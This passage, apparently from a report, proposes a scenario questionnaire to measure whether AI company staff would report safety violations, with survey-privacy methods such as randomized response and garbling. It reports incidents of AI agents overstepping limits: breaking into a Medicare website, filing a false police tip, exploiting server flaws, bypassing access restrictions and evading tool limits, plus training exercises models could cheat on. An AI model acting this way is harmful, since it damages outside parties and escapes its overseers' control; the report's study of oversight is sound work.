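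xAI has mentioned surveying its staff, but the plan has little to do with reporting. In its 2025 risk management framework, it lists a survey of employees' views and projections of important future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. The framework deals with anonymous reports of non-compliance separately.

### OpenAI's longer policy

OpenAI first published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over non-disparagement terms. In January 2026 it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and considers that the new one at least partly meets eight of them, although OpenAI said it had already begun the revision.

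OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the case. These promises address a practical cause of silence, the belief that speaking up will achieve nothing. That belief was the most common barrier to speaking up among Swiss rehabilitation staff, and an employee who hears nothing for months after reporting the missing scores will probably come to share it.

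AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy does not explain how someone can appeal the outcome of an investigation or how independent the Compliance team is from executives, and that it gives no indicators of how well the system works. The policy also omits several duties that AIWI says California's SB 53 imposes: monthly updates to the person who reported, quarterly reports on whistleblowing to officers and directors, and an annual notice to staff about their rights. OpenAI may do all of this without saying so in the policy.

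OpenAI seems to go further than SB 53 on one point. The law mainly protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but OpenAI does not restrict who may use its anonymous channel to raise concerns about such incidents. A salesperson who overheard the researcher joking about the three discarded runs could also use it.

Anthropic has published a policy on reports that the company has failed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy. As of AIWI's January 2026 assessment, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies.

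AIWI advises employees to consult a lawyer before they raise a serious concern, even internally, because company promises may not be legally enforceable. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up 95% of retaliation cases even if everyone faced the same risk. The legal point is stronger, because the US Supreme Court has ruled that one important law, the Dodd-Frank Act, does not protect people from retaliation if they report internally but not to the financial regulator.

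This advice may affect survey answers. An employee who follows it would speak to a lawyer before reporting the missing scores, so she might choose the middle of the scale out of legal caution rather than loyalty to the researcher.

The quarterly reports to directors could become useful evidence, but like any count of reports, they would not show how many violations staff noticed but did not report.

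### Staff surveys in the European code of practice

European rules come closer to calling for a survey. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. A voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, explains how companies can comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

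In Measure 8.3 of that chapter, companies commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, lists seven example indicators of such a culture. The fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework. Another is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on their reports.

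The measure does not require a survey. Its seven indicators are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could point to its leaders' statements and its whistleblower policy instead. Companies that sign the code do have a reason to take the measure seriously. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act, so it won't have to prove compliance another way.

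Even if a company ran such a survey, the public might learn nothing from it. CSET criticizes the chapter for requiring companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. The measure on risk culture does not require companies to publish survey results.

Its wording also discourages companies from asking hard questions, because good survey results count as the sign of a healthy culture and worrying answers become evidence against the company. A senior leader at the Watts Bar nuclear plant reportedly wanted to discipline people over unwelcome answers. An AI company wouldn't need to do that. It could ask whether people feel comfortable raising concerns, and not ask what would happen to them afterwards.

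In Boeing's survey, nearly everyone understood how to report undue pressure, but more than a quarter worried about the consequences of doing so. A company that published only the first finding would appear to satisfy the part of the European indicator about awareness of reporting channels.

The indicator measures general comfort with raising concerns. An employee who says she is comfortable may be thinking of raising a technical doubt about a model, not of reporting a fellow researcher who filed only the fourth score. Movchan Agency's respondents described their own past silence. AIWI's four topics are closer to a study of reporting, but they do not include invented cases.

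## What a scenario questionnaire for AI company staff would ask

The questionnaire below is an example design that no company uses, and nobody has tested its wording on staff. It is based on the police questionnaire because people at AI companies have some of the same reasons to keep quiet as police officers, but differences between the two workplaces change which questions are needed.

### What carries over from policing

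Police officers do much of their work out of their supervisors' sight. AI researchers leave detailed records, but so many that hardly anyone can read them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had accessed real computer systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR. An employee who had worked on that test might have noticed the problem months earlier.

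Officers also depend on their colleagues, who may have to rescue them. AI researchers depend on their colleagues just as constantly, though in less dramatic ways. Colleagues check their code, share computing time with them and comment on their work when promotions come up, and they may meet again at their next employer.

Finally, few victims are in a position to complain. A driver who bribes an officer doesn't want to, and the victim of an AI company's violation may not know about it. When an OpenAI agent hacked into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, the agency learned of it nearly 12 weeks later from an OpenAI email (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Until then, only people at OpenAI could have reported the hack.

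### What does not carry over

An AI company employee could easily be wrong about which rule currently applies. AI companies' rules change much faster than the rule against stealing a watch, which Klockars and colleagues used in their scenarios and which still holds. Anthropic brought five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI's staff have two documents to follow, the older *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI says overlap in some areas. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the new Californian and European requirements. By August it was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

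Staff can also disagree in good faith about technical matters. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training exercises on which a model could cheat, and people then check the warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that these reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. Taking a watch from a burgled shop is deliberate, but a reviewer who dismissed a correct warning may have been careless, or may have looked closely and judged wrongly.

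In the police scenarios, one or two officers do wrong, usually for their own gain. At an AI company, the wrongdoing may be a decision by management, so an internal report may go to the people responsible for it. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring that at least one recipient be a board member when a report is about the officer who runs its policy.

Many AI company employees own shares in their employer, and the shares could lose value if a violation became public or delayed a release. Reporting a violation could therefore cost them and their coworkers money, which isn't usually the case when a patrol officer reports a colleague.

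AI staff may also be able to turn to outside evaluators, who understand the technical work but don't answer to the company's managers. AIWI concluded that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy on reporting breaches seemed to let evaluation organizations use the company's reporting channel. But after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that involved contact with METR, some employees may think talking to an evaluator is riskier than saying nothing.

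### Disclosed incidents as material

Westmarland and Conway wrote most of their police scenarios with a department that had handled similar cases. A designer outside an AI company has to rely on incidents that the companies have disclosed. Somebody eventually reported every disclosed incident, so the designer has to invent any concealment in a scenario based on one. The designer should tell respondents that the concealment is invented, or they may take it as an accusation.

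The Medicare breach shows how to separate the real event from the invented part. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had documented this by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Information Age reports that the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay.

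Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach. If no employee knew about it during that time, the delay happened because OpenAI hadn't detected it, and a survey of willingness to report wouldn't help explain it. The last 29 days are more useful for a scenario because people at the company knew about the breach by then. They may have needed that time to work out what the agent had done, so a designer who wants a clear violation would have to invent a worse reason for waiting.

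In a second incident, an Anthropic model left a false tip about a murder on a Philadelphia police website for unsolved killings, writing "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026)). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police complained the company had not informed them for months.

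Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unwanted action. Its models had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that it had notified every government agency involved. Cases like these suit the middle of a survey because a busy engineer could plausibly consider them too trivial to log.

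A more serious case comes from Anthropic's own risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with the company's models. Anthropic disclosed the gap and revised its earlier assessment to be less favourable. A scenario can describe the same gap but add a fictional executive who hides it.

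A subtler scenario could involve pressure to soften a report's wording. It must make clear that the evidence hasn't changed and that the writer disagrees with the new wording, because everyone who writes reports gets comments on them. For example, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

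The last source of material is the companies' rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review done before staff use a new model internally. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. A designer can turn such a rule into a scenario by imagining someone who breaks it, even if nobody is known to have done so.

### Ten draft scenarios

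Before the first case, respondents would be asked to assume that each wrongdoer has worked at the company for two years and has a good record. They would also be asked to assume that they have seen the relevant files themselves and that the facts are not in doubt. The police questionnaire leaves out these last two details.

| What respondents read | Real basis | Invented part |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** A tester finishes a required round of safety tests three days late and records the true date. | A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 | The tester; there is no concealment |
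| **2.** A reviewer with a long queue marks 20 automated warnings about training exercises as false alarms without opening them. | Warnings that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed | Not opening them |
| **3.** An engineer runs an AI agent over a weekend with its monitoring off, because monitoring slows it down. Nothing goes wrong, and he tells nobody. | Anthropic's work on controls to stop staff doing this by accident | The deliberate choice and the silence |
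| **4.** A manager tells the author of a safety report to change "we cannot rule this out" to "this is unlikely". The evidence has not changed, and the author disagrees. | Anthropic's promise that its risk reports will be candid | The whole incident |
| **5.** An AI agent breaks into a government agency's website. The security team confirms it, but a manager decides to tell the agency only after a product launch four weeks later. | OpenAI's late disclosure to Services Australia | The manager's decision and motive |
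| **6.** During a test, an AI agent sends a city's housing department a false complaint about a real landlord. The engineer who notices leaves it out of the incident log. | The false tip to the Philadelphia police | The complaint, the engineer and the omission |
| **7.** A team leader gives 300 colleagues access to a new model before its safety review is finished, and tells them it has passed. | Companies' rules on safety reviews | The whole incident |
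| **8.** A researcher reruns a dangerous-capability test until the fourth score is below the limit, files that score and does not mention the other three. | Companies' published rules on dangerous capabilities | The whole incident |
| **9.** While gathering records for an outside evaluator, a manager finds transcripts of a serious incident. He tells the evaluator that there is nothing more to send. | The transcripts that Anthropic found while preparing material for METR | The lie; Anthropic disclosed the incident |
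| **10.** An executive learns that filters against help with biological weapons have been off for months. She has them switched on but orders staff to leave the gap out of the public risk report. | The gap that Anthropic disclosed | The executive and the order |

The cases run from minor to grave, but the order is only a guess. Staff might consider the false safety review in case 7 worse than the discarded scores in case 8, and a pilot survey should test this. The full survey should present the cases in random order so that respondents don't learn to give a stronger answer each time.

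The first case is a check on the answers, because the tester hid nothing and there is hardly anything to report. If 90% of staff say they would definitely report him, many are probably ticking the approved answer on every case.

Five of the ten wrongdoers hold a senior position, compared with one of the 11 in the original police questionnaire. The list includes breaches that serve an individual's convenience, such as the unopened warnings, and breaches that protect the company, such as the omitted gap. An employee might readily report the first kind but never report the second.

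The scenarios deliberately change some details of the real events. Anthropic's staff would immediately recognize a false tip about a murder, and might answer based on how they thought their employer handled it. A complaint about a landlord raises the same question without those associations. Someone with access to a company's incident log should also compare it with the list, because disclosed incidents may not be typical of what staff see.

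### The questions

Staff would answer 11 questions about each case. The first eight are adapted from the seven in the police questionnaire, with the question about official policy split in two. The last three are new.

1. How serious do you think this is?
2. How serious would most of your colleagues think it is?
3. Does it break the company's published safety framework?
4. Does it break a law or any other company rule?
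5. What should happen to the person responsible?
6. What would in fact happen to that person?
7. Would you raise it with someone who has the authority to act?
8. Would most of your colleagues?
9. Would you challenge the person directly or step in to stop it?
10. If you did raise it, whom would you tell first?
11. What would you expect to happen to you afterwards?

The two questions about rules are separate because a breach of the framework can be unlawful in California, while a breach of a team's own instructions may not be. Each question would have four answers: "yes", "no", "the rule could be read either way" and "I don't know". The police questionnaire offers only a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", so an officer who had never seen the rule and one who found it ambiguous would probably both choose the middle.

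The penalties need adapting too. Demotion means little in a company with few ranks, so the list might include removal from a project and loss of a bonus or unvested shares. When someone in a scenario acts on the company's behalf, respondents also need a way to say that the company should correct the problem without punishing anyone, because an employee may badly want Services Australia to hear about a breach without wanting the manager dismissed.

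Respondents who would act without filing a report get credit through the question about direct challenge. It has its own scale because someone could both challenge a colleague and report the problem. For example, an engineer might first tell the researcher to file all four scores, and go to a manager only if the researcher refused. A direct challenge would be less useful in case 10, since the executive already knows what she is doing.

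The answer options for whom to tell would be a trusted colleague, the respondent's manager, the legal or compliance team, the safety officer, an anonymous hotline, the board, an outside evaluator, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist and "nobody". Respondents who choose the evaluator should get a follow-up question about whether the company permits this. Some employees contact evaluators as an ordinary part of their job, and the answer would show whether respondents think they are using an approved route or breaking a rule for the sake of safety.

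The last question can use the Future of Life Institute's existing list of forms of retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion or a poor performance review, lower pay, exclusion from meetings or information, harassment, blacklisting in the industry and legal action. In answers from 2025, OpenAI said that its policy prohibited all of these. xAI ticked all except exclusion and harassment, which colleagues can most easily inflict without leaving a record. The survey should add "nothing" and "thanks or recognition", because a list of only bad outcomes suggests that one of them will happen.

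Asking eleven questions about each of ten cases requires 110 answers, plus the follow-ups. At eight seconds each, the 110 answers take about 15 minutes, not counting the time to read the scenarios. Giving each person five cases at random would halve the work, but also the number of answers about each case.

### When staff don't know whether an act breaks the rules

Staff can hardly report a breach they don't recognize, so "don't know" counts as a result in questions 3 and 4, even though survey researchers often treat it as a missing answer. What a company should do about these answers depends on whether the rule is clear but little known, or unclear to everyone.

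To help tell these apart, the company could ask three people responsible for the framework to answer question 3 for each case independently before the survey. If they agree and 40% of staff don't know the answer, the company has a training problem. If the three disagree, training won't help, because there is no settled answer to teach.

Staff might well disagree about whether a scenario describes a violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and finds that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. It also notes that even under California's law, it is still unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

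The filter gap is a good example. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises to keep to the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Switching a filter off may therefore comply with the policy if the company reports it. An employee who notices that a filter is off may have to wait up to six months for the next risk report, and then decide whether the change was "noteworthy" enough to belong in it, before she can tell whether this is a breach. In case 10, the executive's order removes most of the doubt, so comparing answers with and without that order would show how much of people's hesitation comes from the rule being unclear.

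The survey must also specify which version of the rules it means. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's rules had been current for five months by early December 2026, but earlier that year a questionnaire that took six weeks to write and approve could have been out of date before anyone answered it.

### Changing one detail at a time

A fixed scenario shows how many people would report one particular wrongdoer in one particular situation. To find out what makes the difference, a designer can vary the details at random, as researchers did with the Swiss cancer staff. Case 8, the discarded test scores, might vary in three ways:

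- the wrongdoer is a researcher or the head of the testing team
- the limit that the model exceeded concerns minor cyberattacks or biological weapons
- the company tells staff to report to their manager, or also offers an anonymous hotline that goes to the board.

That makes eight versions. A computer would give each respondent one at random, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the details that differ between versions.

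Suppose 400 people answer. Ignoring severity for now, they form four groups of 100. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of each group who chose 4 or 5 when asked whether they would raise the matter.

| Wrongdoer | Manager only | Manager or anonymous hotline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| Head of the testing team | 40% | 64% | 52% |
| Average | 55% | 69% | 62% |

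The effect of rank is the difference between the two row averages, 52 − 72 = −20 percentage points. The effect of the hotline is the difference between the two column averages, 69 − 55 = 14 points. But this is an average of two very different effects, since the hotline adds only 4 points when the wrongdoer is a researcher and 24 when it is the head of the team. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one detail depends on another. Here it would suggest that staff mainly want anonymity when reporting someone powerful.

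Some of this could be chance. For a difference between two groups, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p* is the share in each group who would report and *n* is the number of people in it. For the four-point difference, this gives 12 points either way, so the hotline may make no difference at all when the wrongdoer is a researcher. For the 24-point difference it gives 13, so that effect is very probably real. The average effects of rank and the hotline each have a margin of about nine points, because they use all 400 answers. The interaction, 24 − 4 = 20 points, has a margin of about 18. A company needs many more respondents to learn how two details combine than to learn what each does on average.

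The researchers could estimate the effect of severity in the same way, by comparing the 200 people who read about cyberattacks with the 200 who read about biological weapons. Adding this third detail does not make the averages less precise, because every respondent still counts towards all three comparisons.

Each change to the scenario has to alter only what the designer intends. Respondents may excuse the head of a testing team because they assume she has the authority to discard a faulty run, not because they are afraid. Every version should therefore state that company rules require all scores, without exception.

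The same technique could be used to study how owning shares affects willingness to report. Half the scenarios could say that a release worth a great deal to the company is due the following week, and half that no release is planned. This avoids asking people how many shares they own, which would be intrusive and could help to identify them. If people were less willing to report when a release was due, that would show that commercial stakes matter, but not whether people were worried about their own shares or loyal to colleagues who had worked hard on the release.

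A survey could also show two versions of case 8 side by side, the format that best matched the real Swiss citizenship votes. But respondents would see exactly which details differed, and many would guess that they are supposed to treat a manager and a researcher alike.

### Reading the answers of two invented companies

Suppose two companies each give case 5, the delayed warning to a government agency, to 200 employees. Under Company A's framework, staff are to inform affected outsiders "promptly, as appropriate". Company B's framework sets a 72-hour deadline. Half of Company B's respondents work in model testing and half in security.

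| Answer | Company A | Company B | B: testing | B: security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The delay is serious (4 or 5) | 72% | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| It breaks the framework | 31% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| Don't know, or the rule could be read either way | 55% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Would raise it (4 or 5) | 42% | 58% | 34% | 82% |
| Most colleagues would raise it (4 or 5) | 38% | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| Expect some harm to themselves | 24% | 44% | 70% | 18% |

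More than half of Company B's staff chose 4 or 5, so by Klockars and colleagues' criterion they would report the manager. Company A has no majority for reporting. A ranking would put Company B ahead and hide the contrast between its two departments. They agree about the rule and the seriousness of the delay, but differ sharply in their willingness to raise it and in the harm they expect.

At Company A, the rule looks like the main obstacle. Most people think the delay is serious, but fewer than a third are sure that it breaks the framework. The designer can test this explanation by comparing respondents who say it is a breach with everyone else. Of the 62 who say it is, 47 would raise it (76%), compared with 37 of the other 138 (27%). Some of those 138 may be using the vague wording as an excuse, so the gap probably exaggerates how much a clearer rule would help. Even so, the company should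 start by rewriting the rule with a deadline and a named person who can extend it. A campaign to encourage speaking up would be premature before then, because staff would still not know what to report.

Company B's testers know the rule and support it, but most would keep quiet. Of the 100 testers, 70 expect to suffer if they speak up. Only 16 of those 70 would raise the matter (23%), compared with 18 of the other 30 (60%). Klockars and colleagues wrote only that police administrators who meet such silence have an obligation "to find out why", and the added questions are meant to help them do so. More training on the 72-hour deadline wouldn't help, because the testers already know it. If they mostly expect poor performance reviews, the company could have someone outside the department review the work of anyone who has reported. If they fear losing shares, it could guarantee in writing that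 anyone who reports will keep theirs. It should also find out what happened to the last few people who spoke up, because the testers may have good reason to be afraid.

Some testers may be using fear as an excuse, and randomly varying the scenario can help check this. If the testers become much more willing to report when the scenario offers an anonymous hotline, and the security staff don't, fear is a more convincing explanation for the testers' reluctance.

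The security staff have a different problem. Of these 100 people, 82 say they would raise the delay, but only 36 think most of their colleagues would. If the 82 are answering truthfully, most of the department underestimates its colleagues, and the company can easily correct this by showing them the result. An employee who expected to be the only one raising the delay would learn that about four in five of her colleagues say they would raise it too.

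The 82% could also be inflated, and the company would then be falsely reassuring its staff. To reduce this risk, it could first tell a random half of the department and check some months later whether that half raises more real concerns, not just whether it gives better survey answers. It should not send the same message to the testers, because those willing to speak up might decide to keep quiet if they learned that only 34% of their colleagues would speak up.

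## Running the survey: honest answers, small teams and who sees the results

A real safety team may have only 15 members, compared with the 100 respondents in Company B's invented testing department, so its members are easier to identify than most police officers. The 30-agency police survey had about 108 respondents per agency, so most officers could state their rank and length of service and still share both with several colleagues. If an AI company asks its 15-person safety team for their role (four options) and length of service (three options), there are 12 possible combinations, and several people will probably have one that nobody else has. A manager who reads that a research engineer with less than a year's service expects retaliation may know at once who it is.

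### Protecting people in small teams

The simplest protection is to ask fewer background questions. A company could ask only which department people work in and whether they manage anyone, but then it couldn't compare new staff with experienced staff. In two of the British police forces, these groups gave quite different answers.

The survey's host can also withhold results for small groups, such as those with fewer than ten respondents. But a minimum size offers little protection if readers can subtract one result from another. Suppose 12 of a department's 25 respondents say they would keep quiet, and the host also publishes the figure for a team of 20 within it, 8 of whom would keep quiet. Anyone can work out that four of the other five would too. A unanimous result also reveals every member's answer, as when all ten members of a team expect to suffer for reporting. The host should fix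 the groups before the survey starts, avoid overlapping ones, and give extreme results only as a range, such as "more than 80%". It should also summarize written comments instead of passing them on, because colleagues recognize each other's style.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people distort a sensitive answer only when they have a person or organization in mind, think it could learn their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect a different answer to bring them some harm. An employer can easily meet all four conditions. Outside hosting addresses the second, that the employer could learn the answer. The company would give the host a staff list, and the host would send each person a single-use link, store the record of who has replied separately from the answers, and return only group results. The contract should bar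 the company from asking for individual answers, and the host should delete the links once the survey closes.

These steps protect individuals, but managers can still punish a whole team. The senior leader at Watts Bar who wanted someone disciplined over survey answers needed only the group's results. A company could reduce this risk by sending team results first to a board member or an outside adviser, and to the team's own managers only after someone has decided how to respond.

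### Randomized response

Staff may feel that some questions are too risky to answer honestly, even with an outside host. For example, an AI company might want to know how many staff have noticed a safety violation in the past year and told nobody with the authority to act. Anyone who reports having done this may be admitting to a breach of their own duties.

QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* explains a method S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 for asking sensitive questions without learning any individual's true answer. Each respondent spins a pointer that nobody else can see. It lands on the statement "I kept quiet about a violation" with probability *p*, and otherwise on "I did not keep quiet about a violation". The respondent says only "true" or "false", so someone who hears "true" doesn't know which statement it refers to.

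Let *π* be the share of staff who kept quiet. The answer "true" comes from people who kept quiet and got the first statement (a share of *pπ*) and from people who did not keep quiet and got the other one (a share of (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)). The expected share of "true" answers is therefore

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*).

The survey provides an estimate of *λ*, and the designer chose *p*, so the only unknown is *π*:

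*π* = (*λ* − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

Suppose *p* is 0.75 and 80 of 200 respondents say "true". Then *λ* is 0.40, and the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%.

Privacy costs precision, because dividing by 0.5 doubles any chance error in *λ*. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such errors, is

√(*λ*(1 − *λ*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1) = √(0.24/200) / 0.5 = 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. If the same 200 people answered a direct question truthfully, it would be √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 points. A company would need about 914 respondents to get the same precision from the randomized question. Among people who say "true", 0.225/0.40 or 56% really kept quiet, so the answer raises suspicion but proves nothing.

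The extra noise is worth accepting if enough people would lie when asked directly. In this example, the randomized question is more accurate once about a fifth of those who kept quiet would deny it. QuantEcon makes a similar comparison for 1,000 people, where the sensitive statement is true for 60% of them and the pointer lands on that statement 70% of the time. The randomized method is less accurate than a direct question if 5% of the people for whom the statement is true would lie when asked directly, but more accurate if 10% would.

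All this assumes that respondents follow the instructions. Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, tested that assumption by giving 6,505 people on an online job platform a dice game with a $2 prize and an opportunity to cheat. They asked the players whether they had cheated, either directly or with one of three versions of randomized response, and compared the answers with the actual cheating. None of the three versions did better overall than asking directly. Two did not reduce false answers. In the third, the crosswise model, respondents say only whether their answers to a sensitive question and a harmless one are the same. More cheats admitted cheating this way, but the method also counted more honest players as cheats.

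Careless answers can produce such false positives. Suppose nobody at a company has kept quiet, but 10% of respondents ignore Warner's pointer and answer at random. The share of "true" answers would be 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 27.5%, and the formula would give an estimate of 5% for the share who had kept quiet. Real surveys have produced errors of this size. *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2020) cites a crosswise survey that estimated that 8% of respondents had a transplanted organ, although almost nobody in the sample could have had one.

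The method is also nearly useless for a single team. Even if all 15 members of a safety team answer, which eliminates sampling error, the randomness of the pointer still creates a standard error of about 22 points.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a total. The host randomly divides respondents into two halves. The first half reads four harmless statements, such as "I have worked on more than one model" and "I cycled to work this week", and reports only how many are true. The second half does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I noticed a safety violation in the past year and told nobody with the authority to act." If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, an estimated 30% kept quiet. A total in the second half reveals a respondent's answer to the fifth statement only if it is zero or five, so the harmless statements should include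 some that are true of most people and some that are true of few.

This protection is even more expensive. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

(*π*(1 − *π*) + 4*V* + 4*C*) / (*n* − 1),

where *V* is the variance of the number of harmless statements that are true, and *C* is its covariance with the sensitive one. In the list experiments they reviewed, these averaged 0.75 and 0.025. With 200 respondents and a true rate of 30%, the standard error is √(3.31/199), or 12.9 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 55%, which is little help to anyone.

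Blair and colleagues reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that direct questions were usually wrong by less than 10 percentage points. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment gives a better estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.5 points. Most AI companies would therefore do better to ask directly, unless fear of their employer distorts employees' answers more than the pressures in those studies did. Many of the studies were about politics and prejudice.

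A reviewed survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections suggests which questions need protection. The direct question and the list gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician or party. But the list gave a much higher estimate of how many had let the money influence their vote. An engineer might likewise admit that she saw a violation, but not that she kept quiet to protect the value of her shares.

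### Adding noise after people answer

Randomized response has another weakness inside an organization, where people answer repeatedly and managers may try to influence them. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) points out that frightened respondents can ignore the pointer and always give the safe answer. Once most people do this, any other answer looks like a real admission and is no longer protected. Managers can also undermine a list experiment by telling staff to give the smallest plausible total.

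Boudreau, Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath therefore let the survey system add the noise. They worked with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Outside working hours, an independent research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two factories and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. For a randomly chosen part of the sample, the system recorded every "yes" as "yes" but changed one in five "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this to the workers beforehand, so a worker who said "yes" knew that many others would have the same answer on file. The researchers call the method "hard garbling".

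If *r* is the recorded share of "yes" answers and *g* is the share of "no" answers that the system changes to "yes", the share of people who meant "yes" is (*r* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 20%, a recorded share of 30.8% means that 13.5% of workers reported threats. The arithmetic is the same as for exaggerated willingness to report, but here the researchers know exactly how many answers are false.

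When interviewers asked direct questions, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised these figures by 4.5, 4.4 and 4.8 percentage points, which almost quadrupled the rates for physical and sexual harassment. Direct questions alone would have led the manufacturer to believe that both were rare.

The garbling script also included a reassurance that the system made it safe to report an issue, which may have produced some of the effect, as Boudreau and colleagues note. They assume that nobody invented a complaint. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations (2024)* tested garbling in the laboratory and found that false accusations slightly but persistently biased the results. Garbling still outperformed direct questions in that experiment, although randomized response did better than theory had predicted.

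Two gentler measures had less effect in the factories, and neither significantly increased reporting. Some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Dropping background questions may therefore do little to increase reporting, although the result may not apply to an online survey. The factory workers might have felt identifiable whatever the interviewer asked, because the manufacturer had supplied their telephone numbers.

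The table compares the four methods for 200 respondents, 30% of whom have kept quiet about a violation, assuming that everyone follows the instructions.

| Method | Standard error | What someone who saw one person's recorded answer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 3.2 points | Exactly what the person did |
| Garbling of 20% of "no" answers | 4.4 points | After a "yes", a 68% chance that the person kept quiet; after a "no", certainty that they did not |
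| Randomized response with a 75% pointer | 6.9 points | After a "true", a 56% chance that the person kept quiet; after a "false", a 12.5% chance |
| List experiment | 12.9 points | Very little, unless the total is zero or the maximum |

Garbling looks like the best compromise for a company, and it can work even in a small team. The host can decide in advance to record a "yes" for exactly three of 15 people, whatever they answer, instead of leaving the number to chance. If five of the 15 have kept quiet, the standard error is then about 6 points, compared with 22 for randomized response. But anyone who knows the number can more easily guess who really said "yes".

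Staff also have to trust the host to add the noise as promised. One interviewer in Bangladesh did not follow the procedure for entering answers, and the researchers discarded all 101 of their interviews. An online survey would need no interviewer, and an AI company's engineers could inspect the code.

Adding noise to answers is most useful for yes-or-no questions about real events. It could also protect answers to a simplified scenario question, such as "Would you keep quiet about this?" But it wouldn't stop respondents from overstating their courage because they want to think well of themselves.

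### People who don't answer

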